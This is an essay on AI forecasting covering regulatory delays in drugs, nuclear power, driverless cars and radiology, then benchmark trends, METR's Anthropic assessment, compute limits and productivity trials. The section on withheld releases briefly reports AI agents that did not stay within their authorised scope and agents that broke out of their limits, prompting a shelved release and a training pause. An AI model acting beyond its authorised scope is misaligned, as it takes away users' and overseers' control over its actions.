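Drug trials also take time because researchers need to learn whether a drug works and is safe enough, so not all of that time is spent waiting for permission. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, many because they fail on one of these two counts.

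Scannell now thinks the main causes are competition from old drugs and poor laboratory models. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% today, often at a tenth of the branded price. Companies therefore turn to diseases without good cheap treatments, such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers. For most of these diseases, tests in animals and cell cultures are bad at predicting what will help patients.

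Laboratory tests that predict a drug's benefit less well can cancel out the gain from faster tools. Suppose a company tests many candidate drugs in the laboratory and picks the one with the highest score, and that scores and true benefits both follow a normal distribution. The expected benefit of the chosen drug, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is then the expected highest score multiplied by the correlation between scores and benefits.

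| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.30 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 1.54 | 1.16 |

A company that tests 10,000 candidates with a correlation of 0.3 does slightly worse than one that tests 100 with a correlation of 0.5, so screening a hundred times as many candidates does not make up for the lower correlation.

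Overspending is harder to test as a cause. It fits the flat number of approvals, since spending more without getting more drugs approved lowers productivity by definition. But the industry's falling financial returns since about 2000 should have discouraged waste, and the cost per drug still rose. Regulation probably explains part of Eroom's law, but the evidence is better for the other causes, especially the first and the last.

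Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010. Approvals have roughly doubled since then, partly because genetics has made it easier to develop drugs for rare diseases. Each new drug therefore has fewer potential patients. A forecaster who extended the trend from 2010 to 2026 would have predicted a further 3.4-fold fall in productivity.

There has been no clear recovery either. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) finds that efficiency has stabilised, at more than $3.5 billion per new drug, but that too many drugs still fail in late trials. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the industry's return on research at 7.0% in 2025, or 2.9% without the new GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), development times lengthened again in 2025, though programmes that used AI had higher success rates. The AI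 result is promising but early, and companies that use AI may also choose different diseases, which could explain some of the difference.

### COVID-19 vaccines

The first COVID-19 vaccines took about seven months on average to go from the start of human trials to emergency authorisation, compared with a median of more than nine years for vaccines approved in the previous five years. This is strong evidence that approval can be much faster when governments want it to be.

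Faster regulatory review accounted for only part of the time saved in deploying Covid-19 vaccines. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine three weeks after the companies applied, while a normal review takes most of a year. Companies also ran trial phases in parallel and built factories before they had results, because governments had promised to buy the doses. The US government protected manufacturers from most lawsuits, which largely removed liability as an obstacle.

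Widespread infection shortened the COVID-19 vaccine trials. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and needed enough of them to fall ill to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. By November 2020 they had 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed ten times as many people or ten times as long.

Moderna had designed its vaccine by mid-January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome. The vaccine was authorized 11 months later, after trials had shown that it worked. Trials were needed because other designs that looked promising that year did poorly. CureVac's vaccine, which used similar technology, was only about 48% effective, and Merck abandoned both of its candidates after early trials. Regulators could have saved time by accepting weaker evidence, but they would have risked vaccinating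 millions of people with a product that hardly worked. Faster approval would not help with HIV, because four decades of research have not produced an effective vaccine.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants became more expensive as companies built more of them. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 plants and found that the construction cost per watt rose by about 115% with each doubling of total capacity, whereas Wright's law predicts a fall. Costs rose within each of the four standard designs that the industry built in large numbers, and in three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Constant switching between designs was therefore not hiding a fall in cost within each design.

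*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiled costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and in some places and periods they fell. Since costs did not rise everywhere, something about American conditions must have mattered. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* blames the delays after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when about a third of the US fleet was still under construction. Those delays can't be the whole explanation, because US costs were already rising before the accident.

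Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the comparison uses selective data and "overnight" costs, which assume a plant is built instantly and so leave out interest, a large part of what delay adds to the cost. At 8% interest, a plant with an overnight cost of $5 billion, spent evenly, costs about $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and $7.7 billion if it takes ten. The objection weakens the claim that costs rose only mildly, but it would not necessarily make American plants look better, because Japan and South Korea have built their reactors faster than the global median since 1990.

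Eash-Gates and colleagues split the cost of one standard US nuclear plant design into 61 items to find out why it rose. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the increase. A 1988 government database lists new safety rules, rework as designs changed to meet them, and low morale among the causes of these indirect costs. On this account, changing the rules during construction caused much of the increase, so equally strict but stable rules might have cost less.

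The modelled cost of a reactor's containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Roughly 30% of the increase came from safety inspections and related checks that interfered with work on site, and another 30% from research and redesign. About 40% came from construction crews becoming less productive for other reasons.

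Regulation's true share could be well above 30%. One newer design cools the reactor in an emergency without relying on operators, but it needs a steel shell five times as thick. The change was partly for safety, although the model counts it as redesign. However, surveys found that workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and clashing schedules. Better management could have fixed much of that under the same rules. The 30% also applies only to the direct costs of containment buildings, which were 3 to 4% of a plant's total, so it can't be used to work out how much regulation added to the cost of nuclear power as a whole.

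### Driverless cars

From around 2016, car companies made confident promises about driverless taxis. Ford said it would mass-produce a fully autonomous car for taxi services by 2021. In 2018, Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, ordered up to 20,000 Jaguars for a service that could provide a million trips a day within about two years. In 2019, Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year.

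Arizona is a good test of whether the law delayed driverless cars. The state encouraged driverless testing from 2015 and required no special permit for it, but Waymo did not launch the first service without safety drivers that was open to the general public until October 2020, and then only in some suburbs of Phoenix. Because there were few legal obstacles, most of this five-year delay must have been technical. The cars could handle ordinary traffic early on, but they also had to cope with roadworks, emergency vehicles and thousands of other situations that are each rare.

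Proving that a self-driving car is safe also takes time, whatever the law requires. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a fatal crash to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same rate, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be e^(−1.09n/100,000,000). This falls to 5% when n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles only in 2025. Companies can learn from minor crashes much sooner than from rare, serious ones.

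Rules mattered more in California and New York. Waymo began driverless rides for its employees in San Francisco in March 2022, but California did not let it charge the public for such rides until August 2023. The permit process can therefore account for at most about a year and a half of delay there. As of early 2026, New York still required a human driver, and the law may now be the main obstacle there.

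Several interruptions had mixed causes, with regulators suspending operations after failures of the product or its operators. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the state suspended Uber's tests. In 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

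Liability shapes which products companies sell. A robotaxi company both owns and drives its cars, so it can hardly blame anyone else for driving errors. Tesla has mostly sold a driver-assistance system that the owner must supervise, which leaves the owner with much of the legal responsibility. That let Tesla put its software into far more cars than robotaxi companies have, long before the software could drive unsupervised.

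In February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas and was aiming for a million a week by the end of the year. That is about 57,000 rides a day, or 6% of the volume Waymo had suggested for around 2020. Driverless cars proved possible, which some people had denied, but the forecasts of the 2010s were far too early, mainly because the cars were not ready.

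### Radiology software

Much of the software that reads medical scans has already passed the regulator. By 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found that only products for two conditions, coronary artery disease and diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 insurance claims each. Insurance claims don't include software that hospitals pay for out of their own budgets, so actual use was higher, but it was concentrated in a few products.

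Part of the explanation is that clearance does not require a product to be useful in a busy hospital. Companies can often obtain it by using stored scans to show that their software is similar enough to an existing product. A typical program checks for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. The number of cleared products therefore overstates how much of the job is ready for automation.

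AI for breast screening is closer to ready. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women, AI helped decide which scans needed only one reader. This reduced the reading workload by 44% and found more cancers than standard double reading. The United States can't get the same reduction because one radiologist usually reads each scan, and federal law requires a qualified doctor to interpret it. If software became good enough to replace that radiologist, the law would still prevent it.

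Liability also gives radiologists a reason to be wary of AI. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), about 56% of mock jurors held a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed when no AI was involved, but 73% did when an AI system had flagged the bleed. So a doctor who uses the software takes on an added legal risk each time they overrule it. The cases were hypothetical, and few courts have ruled on the question.

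### Chatbots and withheld releases

Chatbots needed no approval, so OpenAI could release ChatGPT as a free website in November 2022 without proving that its answers were correct. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people now use leading AI systems every week. Regulators could still act after release. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about a month in 2023, but by then millions of people had tried it.

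General chatbots can also bypass approval in regulated fields. A patient can ask one about a rash without waiting for a hospital to buy a certified diagnostic tool. But no insurer pays for that answer and no doctor is responsible for it, so the patient gets access to the capability without it becoming part of medical care.

AI developers sometimes delay their own releases, but a developer acting alone can hold back a capability only until a competitor releases it. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared misuse. Other researchers published a similar model before the nine months were over.

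In a higher-stakes case, OpenAI chose in September 2026 to restrict a capability that its model already had. In *Path to Astra*, the company classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It began releasing the model on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The model was therefore available for writing and programming days after its release began, but most people had no date for access to its most powerful cyber capabilities.

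On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No law required the delay. An agent that does things its user did not authorise is also a defective product, so this delay resembles the long wait for driverless cars more than a wait for a permit.

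OpenAI had already said it would pause training and other tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A pause like this also affects future capability, whereas withholding a release affects only use outside the company. The day after the report, OpenAI and five other technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described the accord as self-policing, and nobody can enforce it in court.

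A developer can use a model in its own research and publish the results while withholding the model from the public. In early October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released.

### Whether faster progress provokes more restriction

If rules respond to progress, a forecaster can't treat them as a fixed delay. Leicht's *Homeostatic AI Progress* argues that very fast progress slows itself down. A homeostatic system corrects its own deviations, as a thermostat does. Leicht gives three mechanisms. A research company that has to serve a rapidly growing number of customers becomes larger and more bureaucratic. Popular products also use chips that researchers need. And if AI suddenly disrupts people's work and lives, they have less time to adapt and more reason to demand restrictions.

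Under the second mechanism, if an AI agent works twice as long on each task and people give it twice as many tasks, it needs four times as much computing power. Leicht doubts that efficiency gains, which cut prices about threefold a year, can keep up with such growth. But customers also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. The mechanism is strongest over a year or two, before companies can build new factories and power stations.

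The cases only partly support his third mechanism. Restrictions on nuclear plants, Uber and Cruise tightened after particular accidents, and OpenAI's pause followed incidents in which its agents broke out of their limits. None of these was a response to speed itself. Faster progress may still lead to more restrictions if more powerful systems come into use before their developers understand them, which makes accidents more likely.

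Governments can also respond to a promising technology by loosening their rules. They did so for COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2026 the FDA cut its default requirement for new drugs from two trials to one. A forecaster who assumed that every advance would meet equal resistance would have been badly wrong in 2020.

Leicht admits that his argument would be much weaker if AI greatly accelerated its own development. He also doubts that companies could keep improving models without releasing them, because investors will want to see real customers. That seems right over several years, but a company with enough money can continue for several months, so pressure from investors might come too late to influence the next model or two.

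### Why these cases give no average lag

The average delay in these cases is a poor guide to how many years to add to a capability date, because people choose such cases for being memorable, and long delays are easier to remember. Suppose that out of 100 technologies, 80 take two years to come into use and 20 take 20 years. The true average is 5.6 years, but someone who collects five famous slow cases and one fast one gets an average of 17.

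The lag before Waymo's public service in Phoenix also depends on the starting date chosen. It is 11 years from the start of Google's driverless-car project in 2009, 34 years from the first computer-driven van at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, and three years from the first rides without anyone at the wheel on Arizona's public roads in 2017.

Even a perfectly accurate average delay would combine delays with different causes. A new law could quickly end New York's requirement for a human driver, but no law could have made Ford's self-driving car work by 2021. The delays from several simultaneous obstacles also can't simply be added together, because after one obstacle is removed, another may still prevent deployment. For example, FDA clearance of radiology software left questions of payment, liability and usefulness unresolved.

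## AI benchmark trends: is progress exponential, and is it speeding up?

Most of the evidence about how well AI works comes from benchmarks, but a single benchmark seldom lasts long enough to show a trend. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, AI systems soon reach nearly full marks, and researchers then write a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index avoid this problem by putting many tests on one scale.

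### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first needs tasks that range from trivial to very hard. For the original 2025 version, it combined three sets of tasks. The easiest tasks were 66 single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest included research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

METR then measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has each AI model attempt the tasks, and records how often it succeeds. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline:

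P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β measures how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. If a task takes a person exactly h, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time. A time horizon of 12 hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, which may be only a few minutes.

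The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. The table applies it to a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6. It also shows how long a user would wait for the horizon at each success rate to reach 12 hours if horizons double every four months.

| Success rate | Task length | Wait for 12 hours at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | none |
| 80% | 2.4 hours | 9 months |
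| 95% | 24 minutes | 20 months |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 31 months |

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main weakness of generative AI. The table partly supports him, since a model that completes day-long tasks half the time may be dependable only on tasks that take a few minutes. But if β stays the same, a stricter standard delays each milestone by a fixed number of months and leaves the doubling time unchanged. The 99% row is the least trustworthy, because no model can reach 99% if more than one task in a hundred is faulty.

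### Doubling times by period

Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, January 2026) used a larger set of tasks and found much faster growth in recent years than the seven-month doubling in METR's original data.

| Period and version | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |
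| Update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These rates differ partly because progress did speed up. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists METR's figures for several well-known models. GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in March 2023, and o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, could do 40-minute tasks in December 2024, so task length doubled about every six months. GPT-5 could do three-hour tasks in August 2025, a doubling time of less than four months.

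The most recent models are also the hardest to measure. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set, so the interval around its 12-hour estimate is wide, from about 5 hours to 66. Compared with GPT-5, released six months earlier, 12 hours implies a doubling every three months, 5 hours implies one every eight months, and 66 hours implies one about every six weeks. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months could be a statistical artefact.

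Errors in task times could also distort the trend. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. If METR's times were too long by the same factor for every task, all horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be correct. If it overestimated only the long tasks, the trend would look too steep. For example, if Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon should have been 6 hours, the doubling time since GPT-4 would be 5.4 months rather than 4.7, making growth noticeably slower but still exponential.

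In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure is almost worthless because METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers and used tasks unlike real work. A computer can score every task, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none requires dealing with other people or AI agents. The objection to the sample affects mainly the level of the curve, for the reason just given. The objection to the tasks is more serious, because even a perfectly measured trend in artificial tasks could be a poor guide to ordinary ones.

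On 20 November 2026, METR answered some of these criticisms with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Growth from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September would be a doubling every four months. This agrees fairly well with the new trend, but it is only a rough check because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

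A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January. The update is therefore good evidence that fast exponential growth has continued, but it doesn't show that growth is still speeding up.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index covers more kinds of tests than METR's measure and needs no human times. It treats each benchmark like an exam question. If C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and a how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, the expected score is

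score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI estimates all the values of C, D and a together from published results. If one model has scores on tests 1 and 2 and another has scores on tests 2 and 3, their scores on test 2 make it possible to place both models on the same scale.

The units of this scale are arbitrary, so a score of 160 does not mean a model is twice as good as one that scores 80. But each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so a steady gain in points is exponential growth in the odds. It also corresponds roughly to exponential growth in time horizons. With scores rising 14 points a year and time horizons doubling 3.3 times a year, each doubling corresponds to about four points.

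Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90% faster than the earlier rate of about 8. A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so such a finding needs support from later data, which it has had so far. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch AI's more recent estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

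The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 probably explains part of the change. Since then, the index for the industry's best public models has risen in a nearly straight line, so the faster progress of 2024 has lasted but hasn't clearly accelerated again. Marcus similarly notes that Mythos, an Anthropic model whose 16-hour horizon caused alarm in the spring, was not far off the trend on the Epoch index.

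A single index also hides how unevenly models perform across domains. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives Astra 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering equals about five months of progress at the current rate. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower than Astra overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167.

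### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public models lag behind what companies can do, because a company may use a model for months before releasing it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a rare look inside one company. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models, along with records of computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

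METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier rate. Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR found that scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the index's growth, while METR's overall judgement, which has a range of 1.3 to 3, also draws on interviews and confidential data. Some accounts confuse the two ranges. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes both from the report. Different choices of benchmarks, models and statistical methods produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, though most were close to 2.

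METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Since the pace of progress doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The timing is consistent with this guess, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code for hours at a time. But other causes probably played a large part at first, as METR acknowledges.

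Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to informal polls and interviews reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. These claims may be inflated, but a 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If the parts of the work come in fixed proportions, speeding up 55% of it 12-fold doubles the overall pace. The earlier sixfold gain on the same 55% would already have made the overall pace 1.8 times as fast.

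Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. Until others can see more, accepting the 80% figure mostly means trusting METR's judgement, while the index figure at least has a published method and error range.

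The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that the acceleration was below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of that document. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic has since declared the threshold crossed, in its filing for a stock-market listing. The company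 based this on its current pace and on what it expects from its next models.

### Four ways to read the acceleration

The benchmark scores alone are not enough to establish what happened at Anthropic. In the table, which uses made-up numbers close to METR's ratio, scores rise by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after.

| Explanation | What changed | Expected gain next year |
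|---|---|---|
| Lasting acceleration | The yearly rate rose from 10 to 19 | 19 points |
| One-off jump | The rate rose to 14, and a larger model added 5 points once | 14 points |
| Slow baseline | The earlier rate was really about 14, and the new rate is 19 | 19 points |
| Training for checkable tasks | Test scores sped up more than other abilities | 19 points, but less progress elsewhere |

Ord favours the one-off jump because Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier Anthropic models, and such runs usually bring a sudden gain. 80,000 Hours reports that when he allows for this, the rate of progress is only about 1.4 times the old one, which still leaves some acceleration. Scores for public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in the rate. But METR also had scores for three newer internal models, and Mowshowitz argues that a jump alone no longer fits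 when these are included. A one-off jump does not repeat, so a few more models should show whether it or a lasting acceleration is closer to the truth.

METR raised the possibility that the baseline was slow. When it included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of 1.4 times, the same figure as Ord's but from a different calculation. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. If its true rate before October 2025 was 36% higher than METR measured, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 times to 1.4. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

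If the baseline underestimates how fast progress used to be, the evidence for acceleration is weaker, but the current rate is unchanged. The current rate matters more for predicting next year's models, but finding out whether AI is speeding up its own development requires an accurate baseline.

METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or another AI model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, list this among METR's reasons why it may have overstated the acceleration. If companies train harder on tasks that resemble tests, scores will rise faster than general ability. Mathematics doesn't fit this explanation well, since its answers are easy to check but METR found that math scores were rising hardly any faster than before. Math benchmarks may also be missing real gains, because models have recently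 helped to solve famous open problems.

Some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely unless the apparent speed-up is purely an artefact of measurement, and a factor of 1.4 is easier to defend than a factor of 2. The industry-wide trend gives less reason to expect a sudden change. One company can double its own pace without raising the industry's rate if it started behind or has not yet released its best models.

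### Whether gains in mathematics and coding spread

The economist Robin Hanson objects that gains in mathematics and coding may not spread to other kinds of work. If he is right, the trends could be real and continue for years, yet be a poor guide to how well AI can do most jobs. His objection is one reason to doubt the third premise of the original argument, that the measured quantity tracks useful capability.

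The way companies train their models is a technical reason to take the objection seriously. They now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. This method suits work that a computer can check quickly, but a researcher may need a year to learn whether a new line of research was a good choice.

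METR's November update included tasks that depend on this kind of judgement. In one, models had to design new AI tests that METR's researchers would find useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

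These results show that ability is uneven, but a low score now is weak evidence of slow progress. GPT-4 could manage only four-minute software tasks in 2023, but its successors could manage much longer ones. Hanson's objection concerns growth, so the best test would be to give several generations of models the same judgement tasks and compare their rate of improvement with the rate for coding.

If progress in coding spreads only partly to other work, a forecast based on coding alone could be far too high. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons in coding grow about 1,000-fold in three years. If work that needs judgement gains only one doubling for every four in coding, it improves less than sixfold in that time. Applying the coding trend to this work would overestimate its improvement by a factor of about 180.

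Gains in coding probably spread to at least some other work, because many jobs include programming, calculation and searches for errors, and a model that is good at coding can write its own tools for other tasks. Some work that requires judgement can also become checkable if people agree on a detailed marking scheme. But AI companies have the strongest reasons to create such schemes for AI research, so the gains may reach their own work well before they reach teaching or management.

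Real research tasks already appear harder than test tasks of the same length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The METR trend implies a much longer time horizon, of a working week. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing.

### Computing power as a limit

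The steady trends in AI depend on inputs that have also grown exponentially, much as the trend in computer chips depended on more and more researchers. The most important input is computing power, which companies use to train models, run experiments and run the agents that help with research. Computing power was already growing quickly before Anthropic's acceleration and contributed to the earlier rate of progress. So although METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the acceleration, the trend may still need more computing power to continue.

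If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, a company that wants four times as much computing power every year has to spend almost three times as much every year. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $23 billion after three years and $190 billion after five. Better chips and higher revenue can postpone the point where the company can no longer afford this growth, but no company's revenue can triple every year for long.

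Reinforcement learning may have pushed recent growth to a rate that can't last. When companies began using it at scale, they could increase the computing power spent on it much faster than their total computing power by shifting resources from other kinds of training. Suppose total computing power grows fourfold a year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Computing power for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold over those two years, or about 28-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so further growth has to come almost entirely from the total. If this shift caused much of the speed-up since 2024, doubling times should lengthen again even without a chip shortage.

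Shortages take time to appear because new supply takes a long time to build. A large data centre usually takes more than a year, and a chip factory or power station several years, so the computing power available next year depends mostly on orders that companies have already placed. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Even if METR is right, a 12-month forecast is weak evidence about 2029.

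A slowdown in the growth of computing power would matter more the more closely AI progress is tied to it. The next table shows how long the 50% horizon would take to grow from one working week to a working year of 2,000 hours, starting with a doubling time of four months. It compares what happens if growth in computing power continues, falls to half its rate (measured logarithmically) or stops.

| Share of progress that depends on growth in computing power | Growth continues | Growth halves | Growth stops |
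|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 23 months | 30 months | 45 months |
| All | 23 months | 45 months | never |

The first row is based on the assumption that algorithms improve independently of computing power. The second is closer to the truth if researchers need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms, but Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data whether they do. The rows are identical as long as computing power keeps growing at its old rate, so we can't tell from the record so far which is right. Steady growth in production made Wright's law and Moore's law hard to tell apart for the same reason.

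## Controlled experiments: what AI tools change in real work

Benchmarks test an AI system on its own, usually on tasks written for the test. To find out whether the system helps people at work, researchers have to compare work done with it and without it. An ordinary comparison can mislead. If programmers use AI mostly for simple tasks, those tasks will take less time than the rest even if the tool contributes nothing. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who may use the tool, or for which tasks. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike on average in everything except access to the tool, so a clear difference in results is probably due to that access.

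### METR's trial with experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomized trial for METR between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

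Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95% interval 2 to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The developers estimated time reasonably well in general, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts for individual tasks and the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. There is strong evidence against the speed-up they thought they had. The evidence that AI slowed them down is weaker, because the lower end of the interval is close to zero.

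Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues warn that such breakdowns of a small sample are only suggestive, and that their result does not show that AI slows down programmers in general. It applies to experts using the tools of early 2025 on familiar code.

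### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wider use. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval: 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

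Both intervals include zero, but the change from 19% slower in the first trial to 18% faster is larger than chance would usually produce, at about 2.3 standard errors if the two results are independent. Part of the change could still come from differences between the ten developers who returned and the six who did not.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because people increasingly refused to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and between 30 and 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted holding back tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

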